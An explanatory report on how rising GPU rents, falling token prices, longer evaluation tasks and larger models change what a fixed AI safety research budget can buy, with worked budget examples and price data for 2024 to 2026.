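# Keeping the real value of an AI safety research budget as frontier compute costs rise

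## What does it mean for a safety research budget to keep its real value?

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes evaluation (testing what a model will do), interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) and alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend). The work needs people, and much of it also needs compute, the processing power used to train, run or study AI models. A company or funder usually sets the budget for both as a sum of money, called the nominal budget. Its real value is what that money can buy, measured against prices at a stated base date. The real value of a fixed nominal budget changes when salaries or compute prices change.

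### Who does the research and how they get compute

The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), one person's count, lists roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. These people work in AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities. How a team gets its compute determines whether a price rise affects its budget.

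A safety team inside a lab, meaning a company that builds frontier models (the most capable models at a given date), may never be billed for the compute it uses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its finances in October 2026 ahead of a stock market listing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company runs its compute as one pool shared by all workloads. Most of it comes through multi-year contracts with cloud providers and some through five-year equipment leases. The company also plans its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and serving customers.

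A team in that position has to worry about its priority for chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which safety research, capability research (work meant to make models more able) and paying customers compete for the same chips. An hour of chip time spent on safety therefore neither earns revenue nor advances capabilities. As chips become scarcer, the safety team faces stronger competing claims on the shared pool, even if its budget doesn't change.

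Nonprofits rely mostly on grants, which they use to buy compute. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, has fairly typical funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers, and describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. An organisation like this can rent GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and pay by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one chip of a specified type. It can also pay a lab for access to a finished AI model. Labs often meter that access in tokens, the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains.

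SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a rental market in which labs lock in very large clusters for four or five years, smaller AI companies sign for one to three, and short-term renters often get leftover capacity. A nonprofit that needs a couple of hundred chips would probably rent on something close to a one-year contract, so the example below uses the one-year price.

Some nonprofit and academic teams pay nothing for compute. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, has offered safety researchers outside industry free time on a cluster of 256 A100s (an older Nvidia chip), reasoning that many could not otherwise do advanced work (CAIS, *Compute Cluster*).

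Government institutes do their own research and also fund other people's. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project. The fund had over £27 million available in February 2026 and made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports. The fund also offers access to compute alongside the grants, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

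In October 2026 Nvidia also pledged British researchers $50 million worth of compute a year for five years to study the safety of AI agents, as CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported. Nvidia will provide the compute through UK cloud companies, and most of it will go to the wider UK safety and security research community.

Universities seem to have the least compute, judging by figures for AI and computing research in general. Nobody seems to have separate figures for safety. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no cloud budget. Public programmes fill part of the gap. For example, the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first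 two and a half years.

Free access is given in different units. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offer models or AI compute to academic and nonprofit researchers across the sciences, not only in safety. Six gave credits, two gave seats (user accounts), one gave an allocation of compute and one gave a mixture. Six of the ten did not state how long the access lasts. An award can also go unused. Lavinda held a free 25-seat workspace at a US university, where a request for permission to use it had received no substantive reply after 18 days.

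How well a compute grant keeps its real value depends partly on whether it is given in hours or dollars. In a guide to compute grants, the research blog Idle Words (2026) distinguishes allocations on shared supercomputers, which come in hours, from cloud credits, which come in dollars and run out quickly at commercial rates. The guide favors the hours, despite the queues. After a price rise, an allocation in hours still provides the same hours, whereas a credit in dollars buys fewer. Nvidia's pledge is valued at $50 million a year, so it may well lose real value in the same way. If the company counted that sum at market rental prices, a rise in those prices would reduce the amount of compute it gives.

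### Nominal and real value

Take a team that pays for two things, staff and compute, and write down what fraction of the budget each took at the base date. Then find how much the price of each has changed. The price ratio is today's price divided by the base-date price, so a ratio of 1.10 means a 10% rise. For staff, the price is the cost of filling the same post; hiring an extra person changes the quantity and leaves the price alone. The real value of the budget is then

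$$\text{real value} = \frac{\text{budget}}{(\text{staff share} \times \text{staff price ratio}) + (\text{compute share} \times \text{compute price ratio})}$$

The denominator is a basket index, a price index weighted by the team's own spending shares. It shows how many times more or less the team's base-date purchases would cost today. Dividing by it converts today's money into base-date money.

A team needs to use the price it actually pays. One that rents H100s (the Nvidia chip in the example below) should use the H100 rental price, and one that mainly queries a lab's models should use the price per token. The calculation leaves out compute given to the team as free hours, because the team spends no money on it. The formula also depends on the team being able to find compute at the quoted price, which is not always possible. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or similar chips in early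 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out completely.

### A $10 million team

Suppose a team has $10 million for the year. It spends $7 million on staff and $3 million on renting H100s at $1.70 per GPU-hour, the low point that SemiAnalysis recorded for one-year contracts in October 2025. The $3 million buys about 1.76 million GPU-hours, or roughly 200 chips running day and night. (The typical academic's four GPUs, never switched off, would give about 35,000.)

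By March 2026 the one-year price had reached $2.35, a ratio of 1.38. If the cost of each post rose by 4% over the same period, and the team now has to sign a new contract for the next year with the same $10 million, the index is 0.7 × 1.04 + 0.3 × 1.38, or about 1.143. Dividing $10 million by the index gives a real value of about $8.75 million, so the team can buy an eighth less with the same nominal budget. Compute was 30% of spending but accounts for about 80% of the rise in the index.

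The loss of an eighth is an average over the whole basket, and teams rarely cut everything evenly. If this team keeps every post, salaries come to $7.28 million, leaving $2.72 million for GPU-hours. At $2.35 each, that buys about 1.16 million, 34% fewer than before. Keeping the same number of GPU-hours instead would mean cutting about one post in five.

| What the team does | Total cost | Posts kept | GPU-hours |
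|---|---|---|---|
| Base date | $10.00M | 100% | 1.76M |
| Keeps every post | $10.00M | 100% | 1.16M |
| Cuts both evenly | $10.00M | 87.5% | 1.54M |
| Keeps every GPU-hour | $10.00M | 80% | 1.76M |
| Keeps both | $11.43M | 100% | 1.76M |

A fixed budget can also gain real value when compute prices fall. If the price of a GPU-hour had fallen from $2.35 to $1.70, with the same 4% rise in staff costs, the formula would give $10 million a real value of about $10.6 million.

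### Three things that "keeping real value" can mean

So far the test has been whether the team can pay for the same posts and the same GPU-hours. That goal is the easiest to define and check, and meeting it costs $11.43 million in the example. But a funder presumably wants research rather than GPU-hours themselves, and the same hours may not produce the same research.

Another possible goal is to complete the same number of studies each year. Suppose each study took 100,000 GPU-hours at the base date, and the team had enough compute for 17 a year. If the same kind of study on a newer, larger model takes 150,000 GPU-hours, that compute covers only 11. To get back to 17, the team needs 50% more GPU-hours, and its budget has to rise to about $13.5 million with the number of posts unchanged. The 150,000 figure is invented, and the real one could rise or fall, since a more efficient method would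 let the team finish more studies with the hours it already has. The formula above doesn't capture changes in the compute needed per study, because it tracks prices for a fixed list of purchases.

The most demanding goal is to stay the same size relative to frontier development. Allen and Taufer report that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months, the time from October to March. A team that got its $11.43 million and kept all of its 1.76 million GPU-hours would have met the first goal, but on that trend its compute would have halved relative to a notable training run. Matching the doubling would mean buying 3.5 million GPU-hours at the new price, for a total budget of about $15.6 million.

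Anthropic's spending shows the same pattern. Tom's Hardware puts its total compute and infrastructure spending at $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. It estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $1.20 billion and $5.93 billion of those totals, about a fivefold rise. A safety team whose compute spending rose by 38% over that year would have covered the whole price rise in the example, but its spending relative to Anthropic's research compute spending would have fallen to a little over a quarter of its earlier level. This comparison is rough because the dollar figures reflect both higher prices and more chips, and because an unknown part of Anthropic's research spending is itself safety research.

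An experiment on a small model remains valid when a lab builds a bigger one, so a team studying some general property of neural networks might reasonably be content with the first goal or the second. The case for the third goal, maintaining relative size, rests on the idea that the amount of safety work needed grows with the systems under study, so a team of constant size covers less and less of what the labs produce. Gan's model makes a similar assumption, that safety knowledge grows with the share of compute that goes to safety, regardless of the absolute amount. It also assumes that a lab starts by giving 5% of its compute to safety. In Gan's scenario a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a safety team's compute must double as often to stay at 5%. If the team's GPU-hours stayed constant, its share would fall to 2.5% after six months and 1.25% after a year.

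A funder who promises to "maintain" a safety budget could therefore mean $11.4 million, $13.5 million or $15.6 million for the same team, and should say which. A fixed nominal budget of $10 million falls short of all three, because it doesn't grow to preserve GPU-hours, completed studies or relative size when costs rise. Someone has to write a clause that raises the grant along with prices, buy GPU-hours before the price goes up, or find more money later. Otherwise the team has to make cuts, probably starting with GPU-hours, since renting fewer chips is easier than dismissing a colleague.

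## Have GPU time and model tokens become dearer or cheaper?

GPU time became much cheaper between early 2024 and October 2025, then rose in price through most of 2026. The example team signed its first contract when prices were lowest, which is why its renewal was so much more expensive. Tokens have kept getting cheaper since 2023. A safety team that rented chips could therefore have lost purchasing power in 2026, while a team with the same nominal budget that paid for access to a lab's model gained it.

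Nearly all the evidence comes from the commercial market, since nobody seems to publish the prices that safety teams pay. The chips discussed here are Nvidia's H100 and H200, which belong to its Hopper generation, and its B200 and B300, which belong to the next generation, Blackwell.

### Contract, on-demand and spot prices

A contract fixes the price of a GPU-hour for a term of a few months to five years. The two sides negotiate in private, so outsiders mostly learn contract prices from surveys. On-demand customers pay a listed price by the hour and can stop when they like. Spot customers also pay by the hour, but the price moves with supply and demand, and the provider can usually take the chips back at short notice.

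According to SemiAnalysis, GPU providers typically hold their on-demand prices steady until nearly all their chips are busy or too many sit idle, then change them in one jump. A flat on-demand price can therefore hide a shortage, because it may not have risen yet when there is nothing left to rent.

In April 2026 Silicon Data (2026), a company that tracks GPU prices, found that long contracts, which customers would normally expect to be discounted, were hardly cheaper than on-demand rental and that some cost more. It concluded that buyers cared more about securing capacity than about saving money. SemiAnalysis's H100 prices for March 2026 fit this finding. A one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour, in the middle of the on-demand range of $2.00 to $2.70, and the spot index was $2.82.

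### The fall to October 2025

There is little data on early prices. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) puts the hourly rate for an H100 at around $8 in early 2024, when buyers wanted far more chips than Nvidia could supply, but this is a rough figure from a minor news site. From $8 to the contract low of $1.70 is a drop of 79%, though that comparison mixes hourly and contract prices. The size of the drop seems about right, because Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reports that the cloud software company Cast AI found an H100 instance (a rented machine) 88% cheaper in September 2025 than in January 2024.

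According to Latent.Space's *H100 prices are melting UP*, the newsletter was already describing an unusually fast fall in prices in October 2024, and the bottom came in the aftermath of DeepSeek R1, a cheap Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price reached its low later, in October 2025. The newer B200 also got cheaper, renting for about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 and $2.80 later that year, according to Financial Times figures in TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*.

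### The rise in 2026

One-year H100 contracts passed $2 an hour by late January 2026 and reached $2.35 in March. Hourly rental prices, however, fell at first. Ornn, another company that tracks compute prices, recorded declines for most chips in the first quarter, with the H100 and B200 at one point about 23% below their January level, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). A team following only Ornn's prices that winter might therefore have thought compute was getting cheaper, even as one-year contracts became more expensive.

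GPU rental prices swung sharply in the spring. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. It peaked at $6.11 on 30 May and had dropped to $4.22 by 21 June, according to finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026). A team that had to rent at the end of May would have paid 45% more than one that could wait three weeks.

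Silicon Data's rental price for the H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Its B200 price rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Those B200 figures are well above Ornn's for early in the year because trackers collect different kinds of prices, so it's safer to follow one tracker over time than to compare price levels between two.

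List prices then rose in the autumn. On 1 October Nebius, a neocloud (a cloud company that specialises in AI), raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The H200 went from $4.50 to $5.40, the B200 from $7.15 to $8.50 and the B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, so each price rose by roughly a fifth. A team spending $3 million a year on H100s at Nebius' list price would now get 667,000 GPU-hours instead of 779,000. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud raised its price for reserved blocks of H100 time from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October. For comparison, AIMultiple's survey of posted prices at 69 providers gave an August median of $3.38, as reproduced by Akash Network (2026), which itself sells GPU time.

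| Date | Kind of H100 price | Dollars per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Hourly | About 8 | LeoDex |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | 1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | On-demand | 2.00–2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | Spot index | 2.82 | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | Median on-demand list price | 3.38 | Akash Network |
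| October 2026 | Nebius on-demand list price | 4.50 | Asianet Newsable |
| October 2026 | Amazon reserved block | 5.97 | Westenberg |

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a summary of the year in October, using Ornn's data, but press reports of its figures disagree. Asianet Newsable reports rises since January of 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200. iXBT reports rises since 1 January of 54%, 143% and 111% for the same chips, and 9% for the older A100.

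The likely explanation is that iXBT took the gap between actual rents and a depreciation line and labelled it as the rise since January. Asianet Newsable reports that rents stood 9% to 143% above where they would have been if each chip had lost value in a straight line over six years, and those two numbers are exactly iXBT's figures for the A100 and the H200. If so, the real rises are 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200. The match doesn't prove this, and the explanation works only if the line starts somewhere other than January's rents, such as the rent when each chip was new. A line starting from January's rents could only slope down, so every gap would be larger than the corresponding rise, but for the H200 and B200 it is smaller.

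If the example team paid Ornn's H100 price and its staff costs rose by 4%, its $10 million would be worth $8.83 million in real terms after a 35% rise in the H100 price and $8.40 million after a 54% rise. Using the wrong percentage in a grant application would therefore misstate the budget's real value by over $400,000.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's introduction, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The doubling is the top of a range, and Nvidia benefits when buyers believe that its chips hold their value, but price trackers also show rents rising. In the spring, SemiAnalysis had found H100 contracts renewing at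 the same rate that customers had agreed two or three years before.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, likewise said in October that H100s cost more to rent than when they were new, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. That can be true of contracts but not of hourly rental, where Nebius' $4.50 is a little over half of the $8 that LeoDex gives for early 2024. A team that locked in a low contract rate in 2023 could see its rate double on renewal, while a team that rented by the hour throughout would now pay less than at the peak.

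### A partial fall in November

Rents for the newest chips then fell. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays the details. An unnamed executive at an inference company said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had just agreed to lease two Blackwell chips for three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

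SemiAnalysis put the November fall at 10% for both the B300 and the GB300, a version of the chip built into larger systems, according to Investing.com's *Musk: Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig*. This figure probably deserves more weight than the 30% to 40%, which comes from one person. A 60% rise followed by a 10% fall would still leave the B300's price 44% higher than at its introduction. In the last week of the month, prices for the B200, H100 and H200 rose again while the B300's fell further, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

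The size of the order seems to matter as well. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It was also offering H200s for early 2027 at around $5, against an Ornn price of $6.53. Musk said rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for the large, tightly connected clusters that labs use for training. As a seller, he has an interest in saying that large-cluster rents are rising. But analysts at New Street Research, cited in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), gave a compatible reading, that SpaceX was bringing small customers closer to the rates large ones already had. The example team rents about 200 chips, so it would be one of the small customers who benefit.

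### Why rents rose

The turn began with demand. SemiAnalysis dates it to late 2025, when demand for H100s held firm even though Blackwell chips were arriving in volume. More people were running open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on rented chips, and inference overall was growing fast. In early 2026, image and video generation added to demand, as did AI agents, which call a model many times to finish one task. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) quotes Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia, who also says that agents are adding to demand and that more efficient models have not reduced the need for compute.

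Tunguz links jumps in the B200 price to new models, noting that every major release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump. This is weak evidence, because labs release models so often that almost any jump would fall near a release. iXBT points out that the published usage figures don't show how much of the extra demand came from agents and how much from ordinary business use.

Supply could not grow quickly. By spring 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Labs were also renewing their contracts on old H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips did not return to the market where smaller customers rent. In August the neocloud CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of data centre power but only 1.5 gigawatts running, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Galabov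 lists power, grid connections, memory and chip manufacturing among the limits on supply.

Rising memory prices pushed GPU costs up further from January. GPU servers need a lot of memory, and SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers then raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies no longer expected a good return on new servers and delayed or cancelled them, so fewer chips reached the rental market than otherwise would have. The New Indian Express reports that one workstation chip, the RTX PRO 6000, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 by late 2026. It also reports that the research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027.

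Contract prices for renting GPUs were already rising before the memory shortage was at its worst in January, which suggests that it worsened the GPU shortage but didn't start it.

### The collapse that people forecast in 2025

In October 2025, when one-year contract prices hit their low, Cast AI predicted a sharp decline in GPU prices over the coming quarters. SemiAnalysis recalls that most of the market expected Hopper rental prices to drop considerably once Blackwell, which does the same work for less money, became widely available. In November the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of understating depreciation for 2026 to 2028 by $176 billion. He said they assumed their chips would stay useful for five or six years, while Nvidia brought out a new generation almost every year.

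These were reasonable extrapolations from nearly two years of falling prices. But if a funder had relied on them and planned its 2026 grants around a further 20% fall, from $1.70 to $1.36 per GPU-hour, its grantees would by March have been paying 73% more than the plan allowed.

Old chips have stayed in use for years. CoreWeave's chief executive said in August that the company had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. Part of the reason, according to Tom's Hardware, is that older data centre halls can supply only about 20 kilowatts to each rack, while a rack of new Blackwell chips draws 120 to 140. The owner of an older hall can either keep renting out A100s or rebuild the hall.

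Prices could still collapse later. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* (July 2026) predicts that supply growth will catch up with demand around 2028, and that rents will hold until then, after which those for older chips will drop towards the cost of running them. The November falls came well before that date. Given how the 2025 forecasts turned out, a funder would do better to plan for a wide range of prices than to rely on this forecast.

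### Tokens moved the other way

Token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026). Kress gave a more recent figure in November, a fall of nearly 60% since May. If a team's tokens became 60% cheaper, it could buy two and a half times as many with the same money.

The fall in the average token price may not have helped a particular safety team, because the average falls when customers switch to cheaper models as well as when providers cut their prices. Such switching has been common. The investment firm Galaxy reports in *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* that open models' share of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests on to many models, rose from 27% to 75%. A safety team that has to test a lab's newest model can't switch,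 so it benefits only if the lab cuts that model's price.

Spending figures are a poor guide to token prices. Silicon Data's Token Expenditure Index, which tracks what users pay, nearly doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, then fell almost 20% by early July. The index reflects usage as well as prices, and Silicon Data has warned against reading it as a price.

### How tokens get cheaper while GPU-hours get dearer

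The two prices are connected by the number of tokens that a chip can produce in an hour:

$$\text{chip cost per token} = \frac{\text{price of a GPU-hour}}{\text{tokens produced per GPU-hour}}$$

Take a chip that rents for $4 an hour and produces 4 million tokens in that hour, so that a million tokens cost $1 in chip time. Now let the rent go up to $6, while a newer chip, better software or a more efficient model raises output to 15 million tokens. A million tokens now cost 40 cents. The rent has risen by half and tokens are 60% cheaper. (The figures are invented, and they leave out the provider's profit, which competition may also squeeze.)

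Cheaper tokens can push GPU rents up. Economists call this the Jevons paradox: when a resource becomes more efficient to use, people may use so much more that total consumption rises. In the example, each chip does 3.75 times as much work as before. If people use three times as many tokens, demand for GPU-hours falls and rents should ease, but if they use six times as many, demand rises by 60%. RenewEconomy estimates that token use was growing six- to tenfold a year in mid-2026, which would exceed quite large gains in efficiency.

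Weaker growth in AI spending could also bring GPU rents down. Eurasia Review's *Is CoreWeave’s Very Bad Week The Beginning Of The End*, an opinion piece from October, argues that token prices had begun to fall faster than usage was rising, so spending on AI barely grew in August and September. Flat spending would leave inference providers with less money to bid for chips. Rents kept climbing into October, so if the argument is right, the effect was delayed. The November falls are consistent with it, but new US export rules could also explain them, since CafeF says the rules left some Asian markets with spare capacity.

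### Which price each kind of safety work faces

Interpretability researchers need to see inside a model, so they usually run an open-weight one on chips they control. Much research that uses fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) is done the same way. A nonprofit doing this work on rented chips pays by the GPU-hour and has had to pay the higher prices of 2026. The improvements that made tokens cheaper help it only if they also speed up its own experiments.

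An evaluation team that queries a lab's model pays that model's price per token. Its total bill also depends on how many tokens each test uses, which can grow. Uber, for example, used up its whole 2026 AI budget by April, according to finanzen.at, after about 5,000 engineers adopted Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, faster than planned.

A lab's own safety team often isn't billed for compute, and the lab is partly shielded from rental prices. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*. With commitments that large, a jump in hourly rental prices doesn't immediately change what most of the lab's chips cost. The safety team still has to compete for priority on those chips, which is harder when the lab can't easily rent more from outside.

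| Kind of safety work | The price it faces | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and fine-tuning on rented GPUs | Contract or on-demand price of a GPU-hour | Rose for most of the year; some Blackwell rents fell in November |
| Evaluation through paid model access | Price per token of the model under test | Fell on average; the newest models may differ |
| Research on a lab's own chips | Usually no bill; the team competes for priority | Long commitments softened price rises, but scarcity made each hour harder to win |

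## Why can the same kind of safety study cost more each year?

The price of a token or a GPU-hour is only one part of what a study costs. The full compute bill is

$$\text{cost of a study} = \text{unit price} \times \text{compute per run} \times \text{number of runs}$$

A run might be one attempt at a test question, one pass of text through a model or one round of training.

Suppose a team tests an AI agent on 100 tasks, with five attempts at each, and allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At $1 per million tokens, the 500 attempts cost up to $1,250. A year later tokens are 60% cheaper, but the team allows 50 million tokens per attempt, so the same 500 attempts cost up to $10,000. The price and the number of tasks are invented, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used both token limits in its cyber tests.

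### Longer tasks and longer answers

As agents improve, evaluators have to give them longer tasks to find out where they fail, and longer tasks use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. The data cover 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. The relationship is roughly a power law:

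$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human time})^{k}, \quad k \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. AISI had earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If an evaluator lengthened its tasks at that pace, after a year they would be six times as long and each would need roughly 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens.

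This may be an underestimate. AISI also says that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work, which implies a steeper rise than the fitted exponents do. But individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and models may learn to do the same work with fewer tokens.

If an evaluator doesn't raise its token limit, agents will run out of tokens first on the longest tasks, and a failure might only mean that the agent had to stop early. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, and no model completed the attack until it had at least 30 million tokens to use. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents could not solve about 8% of the tasks until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A safety team that saves money on tokens could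 therefore conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

Each further gain costs more than the last because it takes more tokens. AISI found that success rates rise by about the same amount every time the token limit doubles, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens raises them about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, which it describes as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults. Higher limits don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model AISI tried stopped improving within its usual limit. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

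Models also write more for each answer. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before answering, and the user pays for that text. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a model can cost more per question than an older one even when its price per token is lower. Its extreme example is OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 per task in its high-compute setting on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. Longer outputs may be hard to avoid if models are to keep improving. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, accepts the argument that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs well.

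### Larger models

An interpretability team can study the same text with the same method each year and still need more GPU-hours, because larger models do more computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, and that the compute needed to run it is proportional to its size. If training compute doubles every five months, as it has for notable models, the compute needed per token grows by about 40% in five months and 2.3-fold in a year.

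The 40% is close to the hypothetical 50% rise that took the $10 million team's budget to $13.5 million. But the 40% estimate is rough, and probably high for many teams. Some large models use only part of their network for each token, newer chips do more work per hour, and an interpretability team working on open-weight models can keep using a smaller one.

A team that pays by the token may pay more per token for a more capable model. *RobotWorld* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which AI models control robots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash each used a little over 900 million tokens on the same 84 tasks. At list prices, those tokens cost $9,913 for Astra and $34 for V4.1 Flash.

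### More runs to catch rare behaviour

The number of runs goes up when the behaviour under study gets rarer. If a model does something harmful in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once, a study needs about $3/p$ runs, where $p$ is the chance of it occurring in each run. If the model misbehaves once in 100 runs, the study needs 299 runs, and if it misbehaves once in 1,000, it needs 2,995. The average run in AISI's cyber tests cost about $10 at the 50-million-token limit, so the search would cost about $3,000 in the first case and $30,000 in the second. If a lab makes a harmful behaviour ten times rarer, finding it therefore costs about ten times as much, even if the model, the token price and the length of the task stay the same.

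Researchers also need to repeat tests to learn how reliably a model does something. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a customer service test in which agents' success rate can drop from 60% on one attempt to 25% when they have to succeed consistently over eight attempts. Measuring eight-attempt consistency takes eight times as many runs.

### Has the same test become dearer or cheaper?

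Gundlach and colleagues looked at three benchmarks whose questions stay the same: GPQA-Diamond (knowledge and reasoning), AIME (mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). They took the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest token price on offer, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted a regression:

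$$\log(\text{cost of the benchmark}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t$$

Here $t$ is time, and the logit stretches scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how fast the cost changes for a given score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The central estimates were 5.3 for GPQA-Diamond, 11.7 for AIME and 4.7 for SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest.

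Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This range is rough because only five to seven models per benchmark counted as the best of their time.

If these trends continue, a benchmark that costs $1,000 to run on today's best model would cost $100 to $200 next year on a model that gets the same score, and $3,000 to $18,000 on next year's best model. A safety team developing a general method can often use the cheaper model, but a team that has to test the newest model must pay the higher price.

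Later data are less clear. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built price indices that adjust for how capable each model is, using list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of that fall came in 2025, from new models that were more capable than older ones but cost about the same. Models already on sale got only about 7% cheaper a year. A team that kept testing the same model to keep its results comparable would therefore have gained very little.

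Zhu couldn't establish whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. Three versions of the index, covering different months, give annual changes of +36%, +120% and −38%, and all three intervals include zero. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu also had to apply to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

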